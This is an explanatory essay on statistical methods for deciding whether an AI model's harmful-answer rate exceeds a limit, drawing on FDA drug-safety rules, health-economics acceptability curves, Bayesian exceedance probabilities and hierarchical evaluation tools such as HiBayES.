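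If a model gives six harmful answers in 200, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 5.8 per cent. A model with that rate would give six or fewer harmful answers in 200 only 5 per cent of the time. A tester who presumes danger would therefore clear the model only against limits above 5.8 per cent. Reporting the bound is more informative than reporting "not significant", because it shows that the model narrowly missed being cleared against the limit of 1 in 20.

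Nazeri and colleagues point out that the lower end of the interval is often zero, because a well-trained model may produce no harmful responses in the sample. They propose calculating a lower bound with an algorithm that searches for harmful responses the model could generate to a given prompt and adds up the exact probabilities of those it finds. The true harm rate for that prompt must be at least as high as this total, which has no sampling error. A high enough total would prove that the model is over a limit on that prompt, provided the harm classifier is right, but a low total would not prove that it is under the limit, because the search may have missed other harmful responses.

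### The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs

Medicine provides a precedent for requiring a developer to show that an upper bound is below a limit. In 2007, a combined analysis of earlier trials raised concerns that rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug sold as Avandia, could increase the risk of heart attacks (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded the next year with new guidance for drug companies.

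The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked companies to estimate a risk ratio, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people taking the new drug divided by the rate in a control group. It said that before applying for approval, a company should show that the upper end of the ratio's two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, and the drug's benefits otherwise justified approval, the company would generally have to run another trial after the drug went on sale to show that it was below 1.3. If the upper end was already below 1.3, a further trial might not be necessary.

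This made it hard for a harmful drug to pass by luck. A two-sided 95 per cent interval has only a 2.5 per cent chance of falling entirely below the true value, so a drug that really multiplied the risk by 1.8 should pass no more than about one time in forty. With the same kind of interval, the upper bound in the invented AI test would be 6.4 per cent instead of 5.8.

The FDA did not want companies to look only at the bound, and warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8. It also asked for trials that included older and sicker patients, and for an independent committee to judge which events counted without knowing which treatment the patient had received. AI developers could use similar protections, such as outside scorers who do not know which model produced an answer.

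The FDA withdrew this guidance in March 2020. The draft that replaced it, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), reported that none of the heart-safety trials to date had found an increased risk of ischaemic events, which are caused by restricted blood flow, and that some had found a lower risk. The draft dropped the 1.8 and 1.3 limits and instead recommended a minimum amount of evidence, including 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in late-stage trials and 500 patients who had taken it for two years or more. The agency's advisers had wanted further trials to depend on warning signs from each drug rather than one rule for all.

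The history supports both sides of the argument about testing. The rule produced large trials and valid evidence about a serious risk, and no company had to agree with the FDA on a prior. But after more than a decade of reassuring results, the FDA rewrote the rule so that new diabetes drugs no longer needed the same proof. In effect, it used what it had learned from other drugs to judge new ones, which a Bayesian would do explicitly through the prior.

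### The case for controlling errors

The best argument for a significance test is that its error limit holds without a prior. Suppose a model passes if it gives four or fewer harmful answers out of 200. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 20 or more will then pass at most 2.6 per cent of the time, whether dangerous models are common or rare, and whatever the developer believes about its own model.

Defenders can also argue that a fixed rule is harder to manipulate. The developer states the requests, the number of trials, the scoring rule and the cut-off before it sees any results, and an outsider can then check whether it followed them. By contrast, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues describe AI audits in which auditors often examine only 10 to 50 cases, choose new cases based on earlier results and decide along the way when to stop. This approach is practical for finding faults, but it makes rigorous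 conclusions hard to draw, so Zhou and colleagues have developed a testing framework for such audits.

A fixed rule would also have to cover repeated attempts. A developer whose model is exactly at the limit could make ten slightly different versions and test each one separately. If none of the changes affected the harm rate, there would be nearly a one-in-four chance that at least one version passed.

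People can also weaken a test by moving the baseline. In European pesticide regulation, an equivalence test protects against classifying a high-risk product as low-risk for honeybees. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) criticises a proposal to measure the loss of bees from the lower end of a confidence interval around the control group's average, instead of from the average. The proposal's supporters wanted to allow for natural variation between colonies, but the lower baseline makes any loss look smaller, and noisier control data lower the baseline further. The critics also worry that a test with too little power will block safe products, but they object to this solution.

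The error limit covers how often dangerous models pass, but the person deciding also wants to know how many of the models that pass are dangerous. Suppose developers tested 1,000 models, 900 with a harm rate exactly at the danger threshold of 1 in 20 and 100 with a rate of 3 in 100. About 24 of the first group and 28 of the safer group would pass. The rule would have stopped more than 97 per cent of the models at the threshold, yet they would still make up nearly half of the models that passed. Calculating that share requires an assumption about the mix of models, which a prior provides.

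Several common complaints about significance tests concern the choice of null hypothesis. If the tester presumes the model is safe, a small test can miss a dangerous capability, a non-significant result can be mistaken for evidence of safety, and a correction for multiple tests can suppress a warning. If the tester instead presumes danger, the same weaknesses mostly cause delay, which may be expensive but gives the developer a reason to run a larger test.

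Significance tests have other faults whichever hypothesis the tester chooses as the null. The conventional 0.05 cut-off doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be unless someone adjusts it to do so. The p-value also isn't the probability that the model is dangerous. The probability of exceedance has the advantage of estimating that probability, although in simple cases with a weak prior it can be numerically close to the p-value from a test that presumes danger.

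## Where do acceptability curves come from, and what faults were found in them?

Health economists have drawn acceptability curves since 1994 to help health services decide whether to pay for new treatments, which often do more good than the old ones but cost more. Their usual measure was the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, the extra cost per patient divided by the extra health per patient. If a treatment costs £6,000 more and adds a quarter of a year of life, the ratio is £24,000 per year of life. A health service willing to pay up to £30,000 per year of life would accept the treatment.

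### The trouble with a ratio

By the early 1990s, researchers were collecting cost data during clinical trials and needed to show how uncertain the resulting cost-effectiveness ratios were. *Evaluating health care technologies* (Al, 2001) cites a review of 93 economic evaluations published in 1992, of which 24 per cent ignored uncertainty and another 38 per cent dealt with it too superficially.

A confidence interval for the ratio, the obvious solution, breaks down when the extra health might be close to zero. *Thinking outside the box* (Briggs, O'Brien and Blackhouse, 2002) describes a Canadian trial that compared an implanted defibrillator with a drug for patients at high risk of sudden cardiac death. The device cost C$49,115 more per patient and added an estimated 0.23 years of life, or about C$214,000 per year gained. But the 95 per cent interval for the extra survival ran from −0.12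 to 0.57 years. A tiny gain would make the ratio enormous, and a slight loss would make it negative. The standard method gave a lower limit of C$86,800 and an "upper" limit of −C$408,000, so in practice there was no upper limit.

Negative ratios also can't be ranked. Suppose one treatment saves $2,000 and adds one year of life, and another saves $2,000 and adds two. The second is better, but ranking by lowest ratio would favor the first, because its ratio is −$2,000 per year and the second's is −$1,000. A treatment that costs more and shortens lives also has a negative ratio.

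### How to draw the curve

van Hout, Al and colleagues (1994), in *Costs, effects and C/E-ratios alongside a clinical trial*, avoided these problems by calculating the probability that a treatment is acceptable at a given price for health. The analyst begins with a graph that has extra health on the horizontal axis and extra cost on the vertical axis. A line through the origin represents the most that the health service will pay per unit of health. Any point below the line is acceptable. This includes treatments that improve health and save money, treatments whose benefits are worth the extra cost, and treatments that are slightly less effective but save enough money to make up for it.

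The analyst then draws thousands of pairs of extra cost and extra health that are compatible with the trial data, and counts the share that fall below the line. The analyst repeats the count at higher prices, which make the line steeper. Plotting the share against the price gives the acceptability curve.

In the 1994 paper, the pairs came from a normal distribution fitted to the average costs and effects. Analysts of trials now more often use bootstrapping, which means drawing patients at random from the trial's records, with replacement, to create many imitation trials. Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues did this 10,000 times in *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, for a trial of two ways to treat an irregular heartbeat. Controlling patients' heart rate saved money in every imitation trial, so the curve began at 100 per cent for a price of zero. It was at 99.94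 per cent at $50,000 per year of life and fell towards 98.3 per cent as the price rose, because the cheaper treatment slightly shortened lives in a few imitation trials. The difference in survival was not statistically significant, but there was little doubt that controlling heart rate was better value.

The original example had much less data. It compared 25 patients who received a high dose of anakinra, a possible treatment for sepsis, with 25 who received a placebo. The estimated cost was about 4,900 Dutch guilders per life saved, excluding the price of the drug, which had not yet been set. The curve reached 95 per cent at about 42,000 guilders. When the researchers measured the cost per patient discharged alive, there was about a 14 per cent chance that the drug both raised costs and reduced discharges. The curve therefore stayed below 95 per cent at every price per live discharge, but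 it still showed the probability that the drug was acceptable at any price a reader chose.

van Hout and colleagues wanted researchers to fix the relevant price limits in advance. Otherwise, someone could look at the finished curve and pick a limit that the treatment happened to meet.

According to OHE's *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* (2019), the acceptability curve became a standard part of economic evaluations and entered official guidelines in Britain and elsewhere. Briggs, who later did much to popularise the curve, had just started a PhD on the same problem in 1994 and was dismayed to find that somebody had already solved it.

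### Net benefit

A simple rearrangement makes the calculation easier. Instead of dividing cost by health, the analyst converts health into money and subtracts the cost:

net benefit = (price per unit of health × extra health) − extra cost

The treatment is acceptable if the net benefit is above zero. Calculating it doesn't require dividing by a number that might be zero, so ordinary statistical methods work again. *Net Health Benefits*, by Stinnett and Mullahy, develops the same idea using units of health instead of money. In the defibrillator trial, the net benefit at C$100,000 per year of life was 0.23 × 100,000 − 49,115, or about −C$26,000 per patient. At C$300,000 per year it was about C$20,000.

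The table shows an invented treatment with only five draws, each equally likely to be the truth.

| Draw | Extra cost | Extra years of life | Net benefit at £50,000 per year | Net benefit at £100,000 per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10,000 | 0.5 | £15,000 | £40,000 |
| 2 | £12,000 | 0.3 | £3,000 | £18,000 |
| 3 | £8,000 | 0.1 | −£3,000 | £2,000 |
| 4 | −£1,000 | 0.2 | £11,000 | £21,000 |
| 5 | £9,000 | −0.1 | −£14,000 | −£19,000 |
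| Average | £7,600 | 0.2 | £2,400 | £12,400 |

At £50,000 per year, three of the five draws have a positive net benefit, so the curve is at 60 per cent. At £100,000 it is at 80 per cent. It never reaches 100 per cent, because in the fifth draw the treatment costs more and does harm.

### Claxton's argument against significance

A probability of 60 per cent is far from the 95 per cent that a researcher might want before declaring the treatment better. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should adopt the treatment anyway, because its average net benefit is positive. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) explains that the choice can't wait, because patients have to receive one treatment or the other. Wrongly keeping the old treatment harms them as much as wrongly adopting the new one, and it makes no difference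 which of the two is current practice. A significance test favours the old treatment until the evidence against it is strong, and patients miss the new one's expected benefit in the meantime.

Testing cost and effect separately can be even worse. In the defibrillator trial, the extra cost was statistically significant but the extra survival was not. Briggs and colleagues warn that an analyst might conclude that the treatments were equally effective and choose the cheaper one, even though the best estimate was that the device added nearly three months of life.

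Claxton's argument is convincing if the health service can easily reverse its decision. It can then adopt the treatment that looks better today and decide separately whether further research is worth the money. But some treatments need expensive equipment or training, and the health service can't recover that money if later evidence is disappointing. Adoption can also make research harder, since patients who can already get the new treatment may not agree to a trial in which they might receive the old one. In such cases the health service has a good reason to wait even when the average net benefit is positive. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* acknowledges that decision-makers can withhold funding until they have more evidence.

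The assumption that health gains and losses are valued equally is also questionable. According to *Cost-effectiveness analysis when the WTA is greater than the WTP*, people want about twice as much money to give up a unit of health as they would pay to gain one. A health service that accounted for this would demand larger savings before replacing a treatment with a slightly less effective one.

### What is the probability a probability of?

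A Bayesian reads the curve's height as the probability that the treatment is good value, given a prior and the trial data. A frequentist, who does not assign probabilities to fixed but unknown quantities, reads it as one minus the p-value from a test of the hypothesis that the net benefit is zero or less. The two numbers are the same when the prior carries almost no information and the averages follow a normal distribution. In the defibrillator trial, the curve rises towards 0.90 as the price of health increases, which is one minus the one-sided p-value of 0.10 for the extra survival.

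Willan (2001), in *On the probability of cost-effectiveness using data from randomized clinical trials*, points out that the 1994 paper defines the curve in Bayesian terms but gives a formula that describes what would happen in repeated trials. An analyst who reads the curve as a probability should therefore be ready to defend the prior, even one meant to carry no information.

Hoch and Blume (2008), in *Measuring and illustrating statistical evidence in a cost-effectiveness analysis*, propose using the likelihood function instead, which gives the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity. In the invented AI test, where a model gave 6 harmful answers to 200 requests, that result is about 2.7 times as probable if the true harm rate is 3 per cent as if it is 5 per cent. This comparison needs no prior and does not depend on results that testers might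 have seen but didn't. Hoch and Blume add that researchers can keep the risk of misleading evidence low. But the likelihood function only compares one rate with another, so calculating the probability that the rate is above 5 per cent still requires a prior.

Willan's main objection was that the curve depends on sample size. If a treatment has a tiny net benefit and the trial is large enough, the curve can reach 0.99, and a policymaker told that the "probability of cost-effectiveness" is 99 per cent may think the treatment is excellent. Willan proposed estimating the probability that the next patient would get a larger net benefit from the new treatment than from the old. More data would make this estimate more precise without pushing it towards 0 or 1.

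O'Hagan and Stevens (2002), in *The probability of cost-effectiveness*, replied that Willan had confused a true value with an inference about it. The average net benefit is fixed but unknown, and what people believe about it should change as they learn more. They agreed that the usual wording could mislead, and recommended adding "based on available evidence". They also showed that an ordinary trial cannot measure Willan's quantity, because no patient receives both treatments. In their example, the average benefit is known exactly, but the share of patients who do better on the new treatment could be 69 or 100 per cent, depending on whether the same people respond well to both.

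O'Hagan and Stevens had the stronger statistical argument. But Willan was right that people can mistake a high probability for a large effect, and O'Hagan and Stevens accepted that the curve shows only the probability that the net benefit is positive.

### The most probable option may not be the best

With more than two treatments, the one with the highest curve can be the wrong choice. Suppose treatment A has a 60 per cent chance of being better value than treatment B, and a higher average net benefit. If a third treatment almost identical to A is added, the two similar treatments might each have a 30 per cent chance of being best, leaving B with 40 per cent. B now has the highest curve, although the evidence about A and B has not changed. O'Mahony and van Rosmalen (2011), in *How cost-effectiveness acceptability curves vary with the number of treatment strategies compared*, argue that this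 dependence on the number of options makes the curves less useful as an objective measure of uncertainty.

Barton, Briggs and Fenwick show in *Optimal Cost-Effectiveness Decisions* (2008) that the option with the highest average net benefit may never be the most likely to be best, whatever the price. They recommend the cost-effectiveness acceptability frontier, which first picks the option with the highest average net benefit at each price and then plots the probability that this option is the best. Readers can then see how uncertain the choice is without being tempted to pick the option with the highest curve.

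Barton and colleagues also recommend reporting the expected value of perfect information, which is the average gain from knowing the truth before choosing. In the five-draw example, a health service that pays £50,000 per year of life would adopt the new treatment and gain £2,400 per patient on average. If it knew which draw was true, it would keep the old treatment in draws 3 and 5, avoiding losses of £3,000 and £14,000. Its average gain would rise to £5,800, so perfect information is worth £3,400 per patient. With 10,000 patients, no study of the treatment could be worth more than £34 million.

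At £100,000 per year, only the fifth draw makes adoption a mistake, so the chance of error falls from 40 to 20 per cent. Yet perfect information is now worth £3,800 per patient, because the one remaining mistake costs £19,000. Barton and colleagues also found that the value of information rose while the probability of a wrong decision fell.

### The size of the loss

The acceptability curve gives a small mistake and a disastrous one the same weight. Multiplying every cost and health effect in the table by ten would leave the curve unchanged, but would raise the value of perfect information at the lower price from £3,400 to £34,000 per patient. *Spotting the Differences*, a 2021 preprint, describes a version of this criticism. A large enough loss can also reverse the decision without changing the curve. If the treatment in the fifth draw took away a whole year of life instead of a tenth, the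 curve would still stand at 60 per cent for a price of £50,000, but the treatment would produce an average net loss of £6,600.

Groot Koerkamp, Hunink and colleagues (2007), in *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis*, object that the curve mixes up the size of the net benefit with the precision of the estimate. A probability of 80 per cent might come from a large benefit measured imprecisely or a small one measured precisely. They would rather give policymakers an interval for the net benefit, along with the value of further information. Fenwick and Briggs defended the curve in the same issue of the journal, in their reply *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves in the dock*.

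Al, who had helped to invent the curve, defended it in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves revisited* (2013). Al argued that many of its supposed faults came from using it as a decision rule, which was never its purpose, and that it remained a useful description of uncertainty, especially next to a plot of the costs and effects and an estimate of the value of information. That is a fair defence of the 1994 paper, but busy decision-makers will probably use the curve as a rule unless they are given a better one.

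### What carries over to a harm rate

Van Hout and colleagues could justify the acceptability curve on the ground that the usual confidence interval sometimes fails, but that reason does not apply to AI testing. Testers calculate a harm rate by dividing by the number of trials they ran, which is known and is not zero, so the rate always has a confidence interval.

The problem of the most probable option also mostly disappears if a developer has one model, one limit and a choice between releasing and waiting. It would return if the developer were choosing among several versions of a model with different safeguards.

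Claxton's argument applies poorly to AI releases, because a developer can usually postpone a release and the possible losses may be far from symmetrical. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo harm already done or recall a model that people have downloaded. Claxton's principle that the decision should depend on the consequences of each mistake still applies.

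Willan's warning applies directly. If a model gave harmful answers to 5.1 per cent of 260,000 independent requests, the probability that its harm rate exceeded 5 per cent would be about 99 per cent with a weak prior, even though the model was barely over the limit. The full curve is more informative here than in health economics because its horizontal axis is the harm rate itself, not a price. A reader can also look up the probability that the rate exceeds 6 or 10 per cent and see that it is practically zero. A developer who publishes only the probability at the official limit omits this information. Even the full curve describes only how often the model gives harmful answers. A model that rarely gives them could still do more damage than one that often does, if its few harmful answers are much more useful to an attacker.

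## How is the probability of exceeding a threshold calculated, and when does it differ from a p-value?

In the simplest case, an analyst can calculate the probability in a spreadsheet by starting with a prior for the harm rate, updating it with the test counts, and finding how much of the resulting distribution lies above the limit. In the invented test, a model gave 6 harmful answers to 200 restricted requests. An analyst who treated every harm rate as equally likely before the test would find a probability of about 0.12 that the rate exceeds 1 in 20. The p-value for the hypothesis that the rate is at least 1 in 20 is also about 0.12. This match has a mathematical reason, but the two numbers can differ widely when the analyst has real prior information or the trials are related.

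### Adding the counts to the prior

Write θ for the harm rate. If the trials are independent, the probability of a particular run of *k* harmful answers and *n* − *k* refusals is

θ^*k* × (1 − θ)^(*n* − *k*)

Analysts often choose a prior from the beta family, because it has the same mathematical form. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior gives each possible rate a weight proportional to

θ^(*a* − 1) × (1 − θ)^(*b* − 1)

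To get the posterior, the analyst multiplies the two expressions and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the posterior is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). In effect, the analyst adds *a* harmful answers and *b* refusals to the real counts.

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which gives every rate from 0 to 1 the same weight. With 6 harmful answers and 194 refusals, the posterior is Beta(7, 195). It peaks at the observed rate of 3 per cent, but its average is 7 ÷ 202, or about 3.5 per cent, because its tail is longer on the high side. In Excel, `=1-BETA.DIST(0.05,7,195,TRUE)` gives the share of the distribution above 5 per cent. Repeating the calculation for other limits gives the acceptability curve.

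| Limit on the harm rate | Probability that the rate exceeds the limit | p-value for "the rate is at least this high" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 4% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An analyst might read the curve aloud to the person who has to approve the release like this:

> "If we thought every harm rate equally likely before the test, there is now about a 1 in 8 chance that this model's harm rate is over our limit of 5 per cent. The rate is more likely than not to be over 3 per cent, and very unlikely to be over 7 per cent."

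The curve is steep around the official limit, falling from 0.30 at 4 per cent to 0.04 at 6 per cent. Two regulators who disagreed by one percentage point about the right limit could therefore reach quite different views of the same model.

### Why the p-value is almost the same

Suppose a computer picks 200 random numbers between 0 and 1. The seventh smallest will be above 0.05 exactly when six or fewer of the numbers are below 0.05. Each number has a 1 in 20 chance of being below 0.05, so the probability that the seventh smallest is above 0.05 equals the probability that a model with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 20 gives six or fewer harmful answers to 200 requests, which is the p-value.

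The seventh smallest of 200 random numbers follows a Beta(7, 194) distribution. So the p-value is the share of Beta(7, 194) above 0.05, while the probability of exceedance is the share of Beta(7, 195) above 0.05. The only difference is one extra refusal from the uniform prior, which lowers the result from 0.124 to 0.121.

The exact upper confidence bound comes from the same distribution. For the invented test, the bound is 5.8 per cent, because 5 per cent of Beta(7, 194) lies above that rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as equivalent to a Bayesian interval with the uniform prior removed.

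A frequentist can therefore draw a very similar curve without a prior, by calculating the p-value for every possible limit. Statisticians call this curve a p-value function, and the last column of the table gives five points on it. It crosses 0.05 at the 95 per cent upper bound. Some statisticians treat the curve as a distribution of confidence over the possible rates, called a confidence distribution. But its height at a limit of 5 per cent is still a p-value, not the probability that this model is over the limit.

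With counts, there are two such curves, depending on whether the tester presumes that the model is safe or dangerous. Presuming safety gives a p-value of 0.94, and one minus that is 0.06. Presuming danger gives a p-value of 0.12. The 0.06 and 0.12 differ because both p-values include the probability of exactly six harmful answers. The curve from the uniform prior always lies between the two.

### A shortcut that can clear the wrong model

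Many published error bars for AI tests come from a normal approximation instead of these exact calculations. The analyst assumes that the observed rate varies around the true rate in a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. For the invented test, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200), or about 1.2 percentage points. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is 1.645 standard errors above 3 per cent, or 4.98 per cent. A developer could clear the model by using the approximation, because this bound is just under the limit, while the exact bound of 5.8 per cent is above it.

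Bowyer and colleagues tested such methods on 80,000 artificial data sets of 3 to 100 questions each, for which they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point, as if there were no uncertainty. This happened with real models on a 20-question test of tool use, where other intervals extended beyond 100 per cent.

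At the low harm rates that matter for safety, the problem is larger than the 92.5 per cent average suggests. If a model's true harm rate is 3 per cent and testers send 100 requests, the normal interval lies entirely below the true rate whenever the model gives at most one harmful answer. This happens about 19 per cent of the time and makes the model look safer than it is.

Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did well in the simulations, but they had an advantage because Bowyer and colleagues also drew the true rates from a uniform distribution. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as intervals based on the normal approximation. The Wilson interval, a frequentist method that needs no prior, also did well for a single model with independent questions. The study is therefore good evidence against the normal approximation in small tests, but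 only weak evidence against frequentist methods in general.

Some analysts mix the two approaches. The evalstats software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents its results in frequentist terms but uses Bayesian methods for some of its intervals. For simplicity, it still labels these "confidence intervals". It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points.

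### How general is the agreement?

Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, examined the agreement in a different setting, where a measurement equals an unknown effect plus a random error and the hypothesis is that the effect is zero or less. They looked at priors that gave this hypothesis a probability of one half, and assumed that the errors were symmetric and well behaved.

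If a prior is symmetric around zero and has a single peak there, the posterior probability of the hypothesis being tested is at least the p-value, and it approaches the p-value as the prior becomes flatter. So if the p-value is 0.03, anyone with such a prior should give the hypothesis a probability of at least 0.03. Priors without these properties can give lower probabilities. If the only requirement is that each side of zero gets half the prior probability, the minimum is zero, but Casella and Berger considered that class of priors too broad to be useful.

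If the hypothesis is that a model is dangerous, this result suggests that someone who reads the p-value as the probability of danger will tend to underestimate that probability. But the proof does not cover counts of harmful answers, and a uniform prior on the harm rate is not neutral about a 5 per cent limit, because it implies a 0.95 probability that the model is over the limit before any testing. The 200 requests reduce that probability to 0.12.

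### What the posterior adds when the numbers match

The posterior gives the decision-maker the probability that the model is over the limit, which can be combined with other probabilities. Suppose the developer also estimates a 1 in 10 chance that its filters fail, independent of the model's harm rate. The probability that the model is over the limit and the filters fail is then 0.12 × 0.1, or 0.012. Multiplying a p-value by 0.1 would not give a useful probability.

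Being able to see the probability at different thresholds is a smaller advantage, because a p-value function, which gives the p-value at each threshold, provides nearly the same information. But most reports give only one p-value, so readers interested in another threshold would have to calculate the p-value for it themselves.

More usefully, the analyst can include prior evidence. Suppose evidence from similar earlier models is given the weight of 100 trials, and their average harm rate was 10 per cent. With the corresponding Beta(10, 90) prior, 6 harmful answers to 200 requests give a probability of about 0.57 that the rate exceeds 5 per cent. If the earlier models had averaged 1 per cent, a Beta(1, 99) prior would give a probability of about 0.007. The p-value is 0.12 in both cases. A developer who has relevant evidence should use it, but an outsider would want to inspect the prior because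 it can change the result this much.

### Where the two numbers separate

When harm is rare, the prior can determine most of the answer even after a fairly large test. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the model refuses all 200 requests. The p-value for the hypothesis that the rate is at least 1 in 1,000 is 0.82, and a uniform prior also gives a 0.82 probability that the rate exceeds the limit. An analyst who used a Beta(1, 999) prior, which has an average rate of 1 in 1,000, would report a probability of 0.30. This lower figure comes mostly from the prior, which already put the probability at 0.37 before the test. Analysts can help readers see this by publishing the probabilities from before and after the test side by side.

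The p-value also depends on when the testers planned to stop. Suppose they had decided to continue until the sixth harmful answer, and it came on request 200. The data would be the same, but the p-value would be 0.06 instead of 0.12, because different results would count as "at least as extreme". The posterior would not change, which Bayesians consider an advantage because the testers' intentions do not affect the AI model. A regulator may still want to know the plan, to guard against p-hacking.

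The best-known disagreement between p-values and posteriors concerns point hypotheses, which state that an effect is exactly zero, for instance that a new safeguard makes no difference. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, gave "no effect" a prior probability of one half and spread the rest symmetrically over other values, with no more weight on large effects than on small ones. In a standard example with a p-value of 0.05, the probability of no effect was still at least 0.30. With one common type of prior and 50 observations, it was 0.52, so a result that many researchers would call significant was slight evidence for no effect.

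Casella and Berger replied that putting half the probability on a single point favours that point. They added that few experimenters want to conclude only that "there is a difference"; experimenters usually care about its direction. A developer deciding whether a harm rate is above a limit also cares about direction, so the dispute has little bearing on most release decisions. James Berger, who had written the critical paper with Sellke, acknowledged in 2003 that the two approaches would often give similar numbers for one-sided hypotheses.

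### Trials that come in groups

The requests in a real test are usually related. Suppose the testers wrote 20 templates and made 10 versions of each. One template drew 3 harmful answers, three others drew 1 each, and the other 16 drew none. The total is still 6 in 200. The Beta(7, 195) posterior treats the requests as independent, but answers to versions of the same template tend to be similar, so the effective sample size is below 200 and the posterior should be wider.

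Ten requests per template are too few to estimate each template's rate well separately. The estimates would be zero for sixteen templates and 30 per cent for one. With partial pooling, the analyst assumes that the templates' rates vary around a common average and uses all the data to estimate both the average and the amount of variation. This moves each template's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the template has little data.

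For example, suppose the analysis finds that the rates follow a Beta(0.6, 19.4) distribution, which averages 3 per cent and carries as much weight as 20 trials. The estimate for the template with 3 harmful answers out of 10 is then (0.6 + 3) ÷ (20 + 10), or 12 per cent instead of 30. The estimate for a template with no harmful answers out of 10 is 0.6 ÷ 30, or 2 per cent instead of zero.

These estimates are usually more accurate on average, but they can hide a real exception. If the unusual template contained a working jailbreak, its true rate might well be 30 per cent, so 12 per cent would be too low. Testers who see such a result should try more versions of that template.

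The posterior in these models usually has no simple formula, so a computer draws thousands of sets of rates from it. The analyst then estimates the probability that a rate is over the limit as the share of draws in which it is. The same draws can give the probability that the average rate is over the limit, that a particular template's rate is, or that at least one template's rate is.

### What HiBayES found

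Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), provide software for this kind of analysis in *HiBayES*. They argue that if a developer is worried about models that score above 25 per cent on a test, a single score of 24.9 or 25.1 per cent cannot settle whether a model is harmless or risky. They say developers need decision criteria based on probability. In their examples, however, they mostly check whether an interval includes a threshold or overlaps another interval, and do not report the probability of exceeding a limit.

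In the first HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got an estimated 47 per cent of 1,257 coding questions and 84 per cent of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Counting every answer equally would give an overall score of about 78 per cent, because there were so many more reasoning questions. The HiBayES estimate was midway between the scores for the two subjects. Either figure could be the wrong one to compare with a limit. If users mostly ask for help with coding, the developer needs an average that gives coding more weight, and using that average will change the probability of exceedance.

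The second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Ordinary significance tests found differences on two of them, and HiBayES found much the same. Its main advantage was showing the size and uncertainty of the differences. With thousands of questions, the choice of method had little effect on the conclusion.

The third example is closer to a test of dangerous capabilities. Four models attempted 165 tasks that required them to act as agents, usually about ten times per task. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. The ordinary binomial model fit this pattern poorly, and a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, predicted the data better. The pattern also suggests that repeating a task adds little information about how a model would do on a new one.

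Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything together. Partial pooling does make extreme results less common, which reduces false alarms. But unlike a Bonferroni correction, it does not guarantee a fixed error rate across all the comparisons, and a regulator may still want that guarantee.

Another of their rules seems too generous. They treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A model with very little test data would have an interval so wide that it could contain almost any other model's, and the two would appear equivalent only because data was lacking. It would be safer to calculate the probability that the two models differ by less than a stated margin.

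UK AISI's *HiBayES* summary says that all the data came from public benchmarks. The models' true success rates on these are unknown, so the examples cannot show whether HiBayES's probabilities are accurate. Simulations can test accuracy because the true rates are set in advance. Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations with grouped questions, and only a Bayesian method that accounted for the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The normal approximation failed in small samples even with a standard correction for grouping.

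*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up that uses the same software, also found that ignoring the groups biased the estimates. It compared hierarchical models with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of trials. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. Stable estimates are useful when each trial is expensive, but some of the stability comes from the model's assumptions, so a stable estimate can still be wrong if an assumption is false.

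Frequentists can also use partial pooling, through mixed models. The US standards agency NIST compared these models with simpler methods in its report AI 800-3. When the mixed models suited the data, they gave similar estimates of accuracy and measured the uncertainty more efficiently. They needed more assumptions, some of which analysts could check.

### Errors by the grader

Developers often use another AI model to score the answers, and its mistakes can matter as much as the sampling error. If this grader wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies, it will flag about four replies in 200 even if the tested model refuses every request. Most of the six harmful answers in the invented test could then be false alarms. A grader can also miss harmful answers, which would make the count too low. The Beta(7, 195) posterior doesn't account for either kind of grading error.

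According to UK AISI, some studies suggest that automated graders favour longer answers and answers from models in their own family. More trials would not remove such a bias. The institute proposes a Bayesian model that estimates the grader's reliability and the tested model's performance together. When estimating a harm rate, a developer could have people check a sample of the grader's decisions and include the results in the analysis. The probability of exceeding the limit would then reflect uncertainty about both the grader and the tested model.

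### Updating the probability after release

Developers could also update a posterior as evidence arrives from real use. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a system that monitors a deployed AI system and estimates the risks from its data, hardware and model. Each risk is a hidden variable with its own posterior. A risk rating can be any score from 0 to 1 that the analyst calculates from the posterior's average and spread. The worked example uses the probability that the hidden variable is above zero.

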